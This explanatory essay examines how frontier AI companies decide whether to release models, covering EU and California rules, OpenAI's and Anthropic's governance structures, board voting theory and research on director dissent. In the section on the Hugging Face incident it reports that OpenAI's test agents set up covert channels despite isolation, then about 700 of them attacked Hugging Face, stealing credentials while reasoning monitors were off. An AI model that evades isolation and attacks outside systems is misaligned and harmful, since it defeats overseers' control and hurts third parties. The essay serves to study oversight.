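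Under the Code, a company must describe in advance how it will decide whether each systemic risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. It normally does this by defining measurable tiers of risk, based at least partly on what the model can do. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. A company with only OpenAI's two levels would therefore need another tier for cybersecurity, or another suitable way to judge the risk, once a model reached Critical. The company must also leave a safety margin for the limits of its tests and for safeguards that work less well than expected.

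The company may go ahead with development, release or use only if it finds the risks acceptable. If they aren't, or soon won't be, it must take measures such as adding safeguards, restricting access or withdrawing the model, and then reassess the risks before proceeding. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to release more clearly than OpenAI's framework does. The company must also give the EU's AI Office its reasons for proceeding, including the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. Any board could usefully ask for a list of such conditions, because it shows in advance when to reopen the decision.

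The Code doesn't set the acceptable level of risk, so a company with a high tolerance could follow the procedure and still release a dangerous model, but the European Commission can challenge the company's reasoning. The obligations have applied since August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began on 2 August 2026, five days before OpenAI's first announcement about Astra. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself, order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

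California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, relies more on disclosure. It requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, how it chooses safeguards, and how it reviews both before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house. The company must review the framework at least once a year and publish any important change, with its reasons, within 30 days. The law doesn't require the risk that remains after safeguards to be acceptable, or any official to approve a release.

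Only the state's Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53, and they are capped at $1 million per violation. A frontier developer might lose far more by delaying a major model, so the law probably works more through embarrassment and the risk of a public case than through the fine. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework.

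A company can also choose which promises to put in the document that the law enforces. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the EU Code. Not For Private Gain compared it with the Preparedness Framework and found that it leaves out the promise to stop development at the Critical level and mostly covers models released outside the company. If that reading is correct, OpenAI could break the promise without violating the framework it wrote for regulators.

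An early dispute over SB 53 was about the wording of OpenAI's safety framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model at the High level in cybersecurity, without the safeguards against misalignment that the framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own for long periods, but accepted that the wording was ambiguous. In September, Not For Private Gain still described the violation as something that "some have claimed". A board can look for such ambiguities before they cause a dispute by giving two people its rule and an earlier model's test results, and asking each independently whether the company may release that model.

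## Who can stop a release at an AI company

Even a well-worded release rule needs someone with the authority to apply it when colleagues want to launch. At most AI companies, outsiders can't tell who that is. They know most about OpenAI, because the attorneys general of California and Delaware made it put much of its arrangement in writing before they let it restructure, and because several of its leaders later testified under oath in a lawsuit.

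### How a decision moves through OpenAI

OpenAI started as a non-profit. Since October 2025, its business has been a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26 per cent of the business, appoints all its directors and can remove them. OpenAI and the California Attorney General agreed the terms in a memorandum dated 27 October (California Attorney General, 2025).

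A release decision at OpenAI begins with a recommendation from the staff on the Safety Advisory Group. Altman, the chief executive, or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026). The Safety and Security Committee is made up of directors of the OpenAI Foundation and chaired by Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), executives brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases, and it can still delay a release until they have dealt with its concerns.

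The only remedies above the committee are drastic. The business's board can dismiss the chief executive, and the Foundation's board can dismiss the business's directors. Altman's return within days of his removal in 2023 suggests that such dismissals are hard to carry through.

Press reports disagree about who has the final say. Stokel-Walker gives it to Altman, while Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026) gives it to the committee. Both are partly right, because Altman can reject a release himself, but his approval isn't enough if the committee objects.

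Under the memorandum, a contract between the Foundation and the business must give the committee "an effective approval right" over what the business does about safety and security. The committee can also demand safeguards or halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release to go ahead. For example, it could stop the release of a model that lies to its users more often than the previous model did, even if the model stays below every threshold for weapons, hacking and AI research, none of which covers lying.

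On safety and security issues, the business's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) benefits all of humanity.

On safety and security issues, OpenAI's directors can't argue that investors need the revenue. They can still argue that revenue pays for safety research, or that a careless rival will release the technology first, because those are claims about what is good for humanity. The restriction applies to the board, but executives make most of the decisions that lead up to a release. The Not For Private Gain coalition points out that OpenAI hasn't published what it counts as a safety or security issue. A launch date or a cut to the testing budget could be classified as a safety matter or a commercial one, so whoever classifies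 it decides whether the restriction applies.

### How the committee has used its power

In November 2025, Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings (O'Brien, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, 2025). Six months later, he had to answer as a witness in *Musk v. Altman*, the case in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI of betraying its non-profit origins. According to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain, Kolter testified that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions, its requests for information or data before the final review also delayed the model. Kolter said that nobody had pushed back.

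The two requests are the best public evidence that the committee does more than approve whatever executives bring to it. It's hard to say how much more, since OpenAI hasn't disclosed which models were late, for how long or why. Both requests could date from before the memorandum, because the committee has had the power to delay releases since 2024. There may have been only two because the models were usually ready, because the committee seldom objects, or because executives hold a model back until they expect it to pass. In the last case, the committee has more influence than the count shows.

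The requests for information may have mattered as much as the formal delays. A director who has doubts, but not enough to vote against a launch, can ask a question that staff must answer before the launch, without accusing anyone. But a question isn't recorded as an objection, so it may be hard to tell later whether the answer settled the director's doubt or the director gave up.

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra four months after Kolter testified. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) attributes the decision to the company, which leaves unclear whether the committee was involved.

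A committee also can't stop a release it isn't told about. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in the same case that Altman once told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board that reviewed models before release. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, Murati said "no". *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) recounts the exchange from The Verge's report of the deposition. This is one person's account, and Murati now runs a competing company, but she gave it under oath.

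The board Murati described was internal, but Kolter's committee could be bypassed in the same way if it learned about exemptions only from the executive who wanted them. To guard against this, the committee could ask the company's lawyers directly, and in writing, whether they had exempted a model. It could also compare the models it has reviewed with those in use, including models that only staff can use.

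### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face happened during testing, when there was no release for the committee to approve. It is still a good test of oversight because staff had noticed signs of trouble weeks earlier. Not For Private Gain compiled a timeline, largely from OpenAI's later disclosures.

In May, an OpenAI team noticed that AI agents were exchanging messages on an improvised message board. The agents were working on unrelated tasks, and the company had meant to isolate them from one another. Nobody understood the significance of the exchanges. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI rebuilt the server, which happened to wipe the message board, and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

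The agents soon found another way to communicate. About 700 of them then took part in a weekend-long attack on Hugging Face, stealing credentials and copying private code. OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's monitors for reading a model's written reasoning had not been running on these evaluations.

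By the end of June, before the break-in, staff knew about the messages and the suspicious activity, and somebody had judged that the tests could continue. The committee's remit covers how OpenAI develops models as well as how it releases them, so it could have examined these decisions. The public doesn't know whether anyone told the committee about the earlier problems, or whether it had any say in running the tests without those monitors or in resuming them on 7 July. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee its investigation.

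The right fix depends on what the committee knew in June. If it knew and let the tests go on, it may need better technical advice. If it knew nothing, it needs a rule that certain events, such as an agent getting out of its test environment, are reported to it automatically.

The coalition believes that the attack was foreseeable and avoidable, though that is easier to say after the fact. A company that runs thousands of agents will see odd behaviour all the time, and directors who received every report of it would soon stop reading them. This defence is stronger for the messages in May than for the restart in July, because the agents had already crashed a server by then.

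### Part-time directors on two boards

The members of OpenAI's committee are part-time directors. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to helping them oversee the business, although it had hired people to run its grants. The Foundation also had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, was asked in the Musk case whether the non-profit had staff dedicated to AI safety research. He replied that the business was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and described the non-profit as a "grantmaking organization".

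Taylor has a point, since a committee can oversee safety research without doing any, but overseeing it properly takes time. The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case took six people about 78 working days between them. If five directors each gave OpenAI's committee two days a month, they would need almost eight months to do that much work on one model. OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra less than 11 weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra. Without staff, the committee's members have to rely mostly on what executives tell them.

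The Foundation may be able to solve this problem itself. Under the memorandum, the business must give it the people and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and if the two disagree about how much it needs, the Foundation's board decides. If the committee has no staff, the board should be able to say whether it asked for any.

The Foundation's board may be reluctant to ask, because most of its members also sit on the board of the business it would be negotiating with. When the coalition published its criticisms, Kolter was the only exception. A director might therefore approve a sales plan for the business and then have to consider, for the Foundation, whether to stop the launch that the plan depends on. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The coalition adds that two directors who joined both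 boards in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

One advantage of the overlap is that directors of the business know more about what it is doing than outsiders would. They must also put the mission first on safety questions, whichever board they are sitting on. The memorandum is meant to give Kolter the same knowledge without the divided loyalty. He can attend all the business's board and committee meetings and receives the information its directors get, but he has no vote.

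In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation put a second person in that position, appointing Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee, with only an observer's seat at the business. Christiano led OpenAI's alignment research until 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. Jordan News reports his view that AI companies, including OpenAI, are not on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. The Foundation said its governance was stronger with "people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions", which is probably its best answer to the charge that the committee is too close to the business.

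The appointment also seems to meet a deadline in the memorandum, under which OpenAI had a year to ensure that a second director served only on the Foundation's board. The wording is "current" director, which could mean someone already on the board in October 2025, but rejecting a newcomer on those grounds would be odd when the aim was independence.

The committee had four members in November 2025, three of whom sat on both boards. If those three are still there, they can outvote Kolter and Christiano, so adding Christiano doesn't change who has the majority. Christiano also works at the US government's AI testing centre, where he will recuse himself from all model evaluations and anything else to do with OpenAI. His recusal deals with the conflict of interest, but the government loses one of its experts on evaluating models.

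On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that researchers from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company to assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. These researchers could give the committee much of the expertise it lacks, as long as they can report bad news to it directly. If they report only to executives, the committee will depend on those executives as much as before. Two days later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safeguards at each stage, starting with the containment of models during research, which is where the trouble in May began.

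### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic tries to protect its safety decisions mainly by controlling who chooses its directors. It is also a public benefit corporation. Its shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes five classes of share.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | At most 49.9 per cent of general votes |
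| F | One share, held by a company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1 per cent of general votes |
| T | One share, held by the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, unless the law requires it |

The trust has seats for five trustees, who must have no financial stake in the company, and it elects four of the seven directors. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that one seat was empty in October. The four trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity, Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*,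 says the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That may matter less than it seems, since the trustees' main task is to pick directors who will stand up to executives, which doesn't require a computer scientist. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped to choose the first trustees, and trustees elect their successors.

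The founders' single share elects the other three directors and decides most other shareholder votes. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders in the founders' company. Shareholders don't vote on individual models, so the share affects a release only indirectly, through the directors and the company's rules. But Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which would make the trust weakest when employees side with the founders.

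Suppose Anthropic's executives plan to release a model next week and the trustees think it is dangerous. The trustees can try to persuade the four directors they elected, who can outvote the other three. If those directors disagree, the trustees can replace them, but by the time they find new ones, the model may have been available for weeks. The power to choose directors works better for shaping how a company behaves over several years than for stopping a particular launch.

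A single resignation can also leave the trust without its majority of one until it finds a replacement. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), in early October one of the trust's four board seats had been empty since May. That left three directors elected by the trust and three by shareholders. Under the rules at the time, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, so if the board had split three to three over a launch that Amodei favoured, he could have approved it. The flotation may have changed the rule on ties.

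Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as opaque and reports that it can stop company decisions. Its public powers are narrower. The company's charter entitles the trustees to advance notice of certain important board actions, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). As an example of such an action, loops gives handing a sufficiently capable model to somebody else. Advance notice gives the trustees time to lobby their directors, but it is not a veto. The trust agreement was still secret in early October, so the trustees may have powers that outsiders don't know about.

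Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gives the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust something close to a veto over decisions that depend heavily on what rivals will do, but the policy is voluntary.

Anthropic describes the trust as "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI", but the prospectus doesn't make clear who decides whether to release a dangerous model. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he didn't think he had seen any explicit requirement to defer to the board. If there is none, the chief executive could release a model without asking the directors, who could stop the release only if they found out in time and intervened. The board could clarify this by passing a short resolution that lists the kinds of release that need its approval, including releases to staff.

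When Anthropic's directors consider a release, they must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and the company's public purpose. They can therefore count lost revenue as a reason against delay, which OpenAI's directors are not allowed to do on a safety question. But Anthropic's directors don't have to give that revenue much weight, and four of them were chosen by trustees who gain nothing from it.

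### Google, Meta and other developers

Other companies have disclosed less. When Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' safety frameworks in December 2025, they found that only three companies had oversight by a board-level risk committee. The median score for risk governance was 20 per cent, and seven companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. The median score for describing an executive with particular responsibility for risk was zero, though Anthropic scored 75 per cent. Many companies wrote only that they "may consider" steps such as pausing development, and did not make clear who could make the final decision or veto it.

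Governance is probably the easiest part of these frameworks to improve. A company that adopted its peers' best practice throughout would score 75 per cent on governance, compared with 39 per cent on analysing and evaluating risk. AI companies can copy the risk committees and internal auditors that banks have had for decades, but nobody yet knows how to measure the chance that a model will escape control. A company may also have such a committee and auditors without mentioning them in its safety framework.

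Google DeepMind has no public shareholders of its own. It belongs to Alphabet, whose directors also oversee search, advertising and other businesses. A safety committee with an approval right like the one at OpenAI could have made Google wait for a review of Turner's proposals before signing the Pentagon contract, if someone had told the committee about the contract.

Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive and holds most of the shareholder votes. The directors can object to a release he wants, but he can replace them at the next election.

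## Voting rules and the effect of abstaining

When directors vote on a release, they usually decide by simple majority, as they do on routine business. That rule suits decisions where wrongly approving and wrongly refusing are about equally bad. If wrongly approving a release would do a hundred times as much harm as wrongly refusing it, the board should require more votes, and it can estimate how many.

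### How many votes a release should need

Suppose that seven directors have to judge whether a technology is safe. Before they look at the evidence, the odds that it is safe are 9 to 1. Each director then reaches a view that has a 70 per cent chance of being right, whether the technology is safe or dangerous, and their errors are independent. Each vote for "safe" multiplies the odds by 0.7 / 0.3, or 7/3, and each vote for "dangerous" divides them by the same amount. After the vote, the odds that the technology is safe are

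9 × (7/3)^(votes for − votes against).

Approval has the lower expected loss if the odds that it is the right decision are higher than the loss from a false approval divided by the loss from a false refusal.

| Vote | Odds that the technology is safe | Chance that a safe technology gets at least this many votes | Chance that a dangerous one does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–3 | 21 to 1 | 87 per cent | 13 per cent |
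| 5–2 | 114 to 1 | 65 per cent | 2.9 per cent |
| 6–1 | 622 to 1 | 33 per cent | 0.4 per cent |
| 7–0 | 3,389 to 1 | 8 per cent | 0.02 per cent |

If the cost ratio is 100, five votes are enough. At 1,000, the board needs all seven. At 10,000, even a unanimous vote is not enough, and the board should refuse or get better evidence. A simple majority is the best rule only when the ratio is between about 4 and 21.

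Requiring more votes makes the board more cautious, but it also leads it to reject more safe technologies. Under unanimity, this board would reject 92 per cent of them, because one mistaken director can block approval. Better evidence helps more. If each director were right 90 per cent of the time, six votes would justify approval even at a ratio of 10,000, and 85 per cent of safe technologies would receive six votes or more.

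The calculation assumes that directors vote on whether the technology is safe. If a director has already allowed for the harm a disaster would do, and so votes yes only when almost certain, requiring five votes means counting that harm twice. A board can avoid this by first polling its members on the facts and then applying a threshold it agreed in advance.

The 70 per cent figure is only an illustration, because nobody can measure how often directors are right about catastrophes. The formula can still be used to work out how accurate a lax voting rule assumes directors are. At a ratio of 1,000 and the same prior odds, a board that approves a release by four votes to three is assuming that each director is right more than 99 per cent of the time.

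### Committees, chains of approval and experts

The Marquis de Condorcet published the first theorem about such votes in 1785. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), it shows that if voters are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong, their majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, approaching certainty. If each director is right 70 per cent of the time, the majority on a board of three is right 78 per cent of the time, and the majority on a board of seven 87 per cent. But if the evidence is misleading and each director is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority on a board of seven is right 29 per cent of the time.

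Condorcet's theorem ignores what each kind of mistake costs. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) includes those costs in a model of organisations that choose between good and bad projects, and the model's condition gives the same thresholds as the table. Sah and Stiglitz also found that if members are equally prone to both kinds of error, the number of votes required should grow about half as fast as the committee. At a cost ratio of 100, a board of nine should therefore require six votes.

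In what Sah and Stiglitz call a hierarchy, a project reaches the next level only if the level below approves it. OpenAI's release process works roughly like this, since staff, the chief executive and the safety committee can each hold a model back. A hierarchy is as strict as a unanimous committee of the same size, but it takes less work because senior people don't evaluate projects their juniors have rejected. In a polyarchy, one approval is enough, so the unilateralist's curse applies.

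Some directors also judge better than others. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, gave the example of a firm whose heads of production, marketing and personnel decide together. If the two options are equally likely to be right at the outset and the votes are independent, the best rule weights each person's vote by ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability that the person is right. Shapley and Grofman derived the same weights. If one head is right 90 per cent of the time and the other two 60 per cent, the weights are about 2.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The first head outweighs the other two combined and should therefore decide alone. A simple majority would be right only 79 per cent of the time.

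Boards normally give every director one vote, and they lack the records needed to weight votes by expertise. They can still allow for differences in expertise before the vote by having the director who best understands the tests explain them to the others.

### When every director reads the same briefing

Directors' errors are rarely independent, because they usually work from the same briefing. In *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) allow for shared evidence that would mislead even an ideal reader. If the briefing has a 5 per cent chance of being misleading, and each director has a 70 per cent chance of interpreting it as an ideal reader would, a unanimous vote of seven gives odds of about 163 to 1. The odds would be 3,389 to 1 if the briefing could not be misleading.

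At a cost ratio of 100, the board now needs six votes instead of five. At 1,000, no number of votes is enough, because the odds can't rise above 171 to 1 when all the directors rely on the same briefing. For seven votes to justify approval at that ratio, the chance of a misleading briefing would have to be below about 0.6 per cent.

A unanimous vote can be weaker evidence than a divided one. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) examines police line-ups in which a faulty procedure might lead every witness to pick the suspect. If one line-up in 10,000 is faulty, a unanimous identification by ten witnesses is weaker evidence of guilt than one by three. The paper relates this to the Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court that acquitted defendants in capital cases if all the judges found them guilty.

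The same can happen on a board. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that executives have slanted the briefing so heavily that each director is 95 per cent likely to vote for approval, whether or not the technology is safe. A 6–1 vote for approval then gives odds of 364 to 1 that the technology is safe, but a 7–0 vote gives only 111 to 1. A dangerous technology would almost never get all seven votes without a slanted briefing, but would often get them with one. Unanimity is less suspicious when the question is easy, because competent directors would then be expected to agree.

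Asking several AI models for their opinions has a similar problem. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on four tasks with known answers, such as checking whether a program was correct. Asking the same model three times helped almost not at all because it kept making the same mistakes. Open-weight models from different families also shared many errors, with an average correlation of about 0.6. Compared with majority voting, choosing a voting threshold based on the relative harm of the two mistakes reduced the loss by about 13 per cent, or about 16 per cent when the threshold also allowed for shared errors. They tested only modest differences in harm, so these figures may not apply to a board that is worried about a catastrophe.

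Directors also lose independence when they follow one another. If six of the seven copy the chair, their unanimous vote counts as one opinion and gives odds of only 21 to 1. In *The Significance of Independent Decisions in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1984), Nitzan and Paroush proved that if a group uses the best voting rule, independent votes are at least as good as votes that depend on other members' views. They suggested secret ballots as one way to protect independence. The result can reverse if the group must use a simple majority. If the two weaker department heads copy the strongest one, the majority is right 90 per cent of the time instead of 79 per cent.

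The proof does not account for discussion that improves people's judgment, which a board needs. Directors can keep much of the benefit of both discussion and independent judgment by writing down their views before they talk. Neither this nor a secret ballot corrects a misleading briefing, so it also helps if some directors get their evidence elsewhere, for instance by questioning the testers directly.

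### Strategic voting under unanimity

A unanimity rule can change how directors vote, because each director's vote affects the result only if all the others vote for approval. In the seven-director example, a director with doubts might therefore reason that if six colleagues have judged the technology safe, the doubts are probably mistaken. Even after counting those doubts, the odds would be 622 to 1 in favour of safety. If the cost ratio is 100, the director does best to vote for approval despite the doubts.

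But the other six can reason in the same way, and then their votes no longer show what they think. *Convicting the Innocent*, a 1998 paper by Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, showed that jurors who vote strategically can convict innocent people more often under a unanimity rule than under a majority rule, and that adding jurors can make this worse.

If the seven directors vote strategically, then in equilibrium a doubtful director votes for approval about one time in five. A dangerous technology then gets all seven votes about 0.33 per cent of the time, 15 times as often as if everyone voted honestly. A board this small still approves fewer dangerous technologies under a unanimity rule than under a five-vote rule, but under unanimity it also refuses 85 per cent of safe ones.

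This incentive disappears if the stakes are high enough to require unanimity. At a cost ratio of 1,000, odds of 622 to 1 are too low, so a director with doubts should vote against. Unanimity causes strategic voting when a board adopts it to look careful even though a lower threshold would suit the stakes better.

Experiments partly support the theory. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, groups of three or six people made a jury-like decision. Under a unanimity rule, many of them voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their own information suggested innocence. The theory matched individual votes better than group decisions.

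*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) argues that the problem can disappear if jurors talk before they vote, or if a split jury leads to a mistrial. Under some general conditions, jurors then have good reason to vote honestly, and unanimity leads to fewer errors than any other rule. A board is closer to this case, because directors discuss a release before voting and executives can bring a rejected proposal back later. However, Feddersen said that unanimity didn't seem to promote discussion as well as some people had thought, according to *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen, 2002).

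### The swing voter's curse

A director who knows very little about a technology may do best to abstain. *The Swing Voter's Curse* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1995) gives an example in which all the voters want the same thing but only some know which option will achieve it. The uninformed voters are 90 per cent sure that the status quo is better, and they know that at least one other voter knows which option is better. If all the other uninformed voters abstain, one more uninformed vote can change the result only when there is exactly one informed voter, and only by cancelling that person's vote. An uninformed voter should therefore abstain, even though voting takes no effort and the voter has a fairly strong opinion.

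On a board of three, one director may know whether a technology is safe while the other two know only that it probably is. If those two vote for release, they will outvote the informed director whenever the technology is dangerous, whereas if they abstain, the board will always be right. In *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory*, people mostly behaved as the theory predicts.

This advice works only if at least one voter is informed. If none are, abstaining leaves the decision to a smaller group of uninformed voters.

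The informed director must also share the others' goals. Suppose three of seven directors would vote for any release, one independent director knows whether this one is safe, and the other three know very little. If those three abstain, the release passes 4–0 or 3–1, however the informed director votes. If they vote against it, they cancel out the three committed votes and the informed director decides. They should therefore vote against the release even if they think it is probably safe. The uninformed voters in Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model do much the same, with some voting to offset the committed voters and the rest abstaining.

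The chief executive of an AI company is often the best-informed person on its board, and usually wants the launch. A director who abstains out of respect for the chief executive's knowledge leaves the decision to someone with a stake in it.

Feddersen and Pesendorfer also treat the two mistakes as equally bad. If a false approval is 100 times as bad as a false refusal, a director who knows only that the odds are 9 to 1 that the release is safe should prefer to refuse. The director should defer to a single informed colleague only if that colleague is right more than about 92 per cent of the time. Unlike most voters in an election, the director can ask the colleague to explain the evidence, and may then have good reason to vote.

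### How abstentions change the result

Suppose nine directors are present. Four vote for a release, two vote against it and three abstain. If the motion needs a majority of those present, it fails, because it has four votes and needs five. If it needs a majority of the votes cast, it passes by four to two.

If approval requires a majority of the directors present, an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. If it requires only a majority of the votes cast, an abstention can reduce the number of votes needed for approval. Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, uses the first rule for boards unless a company's own rules demand more votes. *Robert's Rules of Order*, a manual that many American associations follow, uses the second. A director who wants to stay neutral needs to know which rule applies before abstaining.

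Recusal can change the result again. If the three directors leave the room because of a conflict of interest and the company doesn't count them as present, only six remain. Four votes are then a majority under either rule, as long as six directors are enough for a valid meeting. Colleagues learn from a recusal that a director has a conflict of interest, but not whether the technology is safe or whether the director objects to releasing it.

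An abstention is harder to interpret when the director has no conflict of interest. The director may trust the rest of the board, find the safety case unconvincing, or want to avoid blame, although abstaining may not protect them legally. Directors seldom vote against management, so an abstention may also conceal opposition. A director who abstains for lack of evidence should explain what is missing and ask the secretary to record it. Otherwise, when several directors abstain, nobody can tell from the minutes whether they had the same unanswered question.

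A director who votes against the release tells colleagues that the evidence isn't strong enough for what is at stake, but may still think the technology is probably safe. If releasing a harmful technology would be 100 times as bad as holding back a safe one, the odds of safety need to be better than 100 to 1. A director who considers safety 98 per cent likely has odds of only 49 to 1 and should vote no. A lack of evidence is therefore usually a reason to vote against an irreversible release, unless better-informed colleagues without a stake in it are also voting.

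If the missing evidence can be obtained, a motion to defer is more useful than an abstention because executives can learn from it what the director needs to know. The motion should name the test or document, who will provide it, and when the board will vote again. In the nine-director example, the two opponents and the three who abstained could have passed such a motion by five votes to four. Without it, four of the nine directors could approve the release if the company counted only votes cast.

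## Dissent by directors and by staff

Directors seldom vote against what a chief executive proposes. In *What do Boards Really Do?*, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach analysed minutes from board and committee meetings at 11 Israeli companies in which the government owned a large stake. The directors disagreed with the chief executive only 3.3 per cent of the time, and on 99 per cent of issues they had just one option to consider. But they asked for more information on 8 per cent of issues and took an initiative of their own on about as many. In 63 per cent of meetings, they did at least one of these things or didn't vote with the chief executive. Counting only the votes against would therefore miss most of these directors' influence.

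### What happens to directors who object

China has better data on open dissent. Since 2004, listed companies there have had to disclose every director's vote against a proposal and every abstention, with the director's reasons. Jiang, Wan and Zhao, in *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*, used votes from 2004 to 2012 to compare directors on the same board who voted differently on the same proposal, so differences between companies or proposals can't explain the results. Directors with more at stake in their careers, judging by their age and reputation, were more likely to dissent. Dissenters later held more directorships and were less likely to be in trouble with regulators. Zhang, Liu and Zhong (2024), in *Network Centrality and Dissent Voting by Directors on Boards*, found that directors with many connections to other boards also dissent more, probably because they hear more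 and depend less on any one company.

Other researchers found that dissent can harm directors' careers. In *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards* (2016), Ma and Khanna reported that directors were more likely to dissent once the chair who had appointed them had left, or when a departure was less than 60 days away. An earlier version of the paper found that dissenters gave mild reasons and rarely criticised management openly. It also estimated that they lost about 10 per cent of their annual income, because many stopped being directors. *Does independent directors' monitoring affect reputation?* found that investors valued directors who dissented, but that the directors did not benefit in the long run because controlling shareholders often decide who gets a board seat.

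These results conflict on whether directors benefit from dissenting, but they agree that directors speak more freely when they don't owe their seats to the person they are opposing. Evidence from Italy supports this. Italian law reserves at least one board seat for minority shareholders' candidates, and Marchetti, Siciliano and Ventoruzzo (2016) found in *Dissenting Directors* that these directors were especially likely to dissent. Better-paid directors also dissented more, while age, sex and education made no significant difference. If the same holds at AI companies, the four directors whom Anthropic's trust elects should find it easier to oppose a launch than directors whom the founders choose.

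Some directors resign instead of voting no, or after doing so. Yang reports in *The Economics of Independent Director Exit and Voice* that after China sharply raised the penalties for failing to detect false accounts, directors resigned more often, particularly from companies that were more likely to misreport. Directors who objected to financial reports often left soon afterwards. Rüdiger Fahlenbrach, Angie Low and René Stulz reported in 2017 that US companies did worse after an independent director left unexpectedly, and were more likely to restate their accounts, face lawsuits and suffer a crash in their share price. The researchers found little sign that a director's death led to such trouble, so the directors who resigned had more likely foreseen it than caused it by leaving.

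Outsiders can take a resignation as a warning only if they learn the reason for it. If a director of a company listed in the United States resigns over a disagreement about its operations, policies or practices, the company must disclose the disagreement within four business days and publish any letter the director wrote about it. This rule has covered Anthropic since its shares began trading in November 2026. A director can still avoid a public dispute by citing other commitments.

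All of this research is about ordinary business, such as accounts, loans and appointments, rather than decisions about whether to risk a catastrophe. Researchers also can't observe the proposals that executives dropped because they expected an objection. The main lesson that carries over is that a chair should take a rare objection very seriously and find little comfort in silence. Suppose that a director objects to 3 per cent of sound proposals and 30 per cent of bad ones, and that one proposal in ten is bad. The chance that a proposal is bad rises from 10 to about 53 per cent if the director objects, but falls only to about 7 per cent if the director says nothing.

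### The removal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors (Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner) dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board but gave no examples. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, found out just before the public did.

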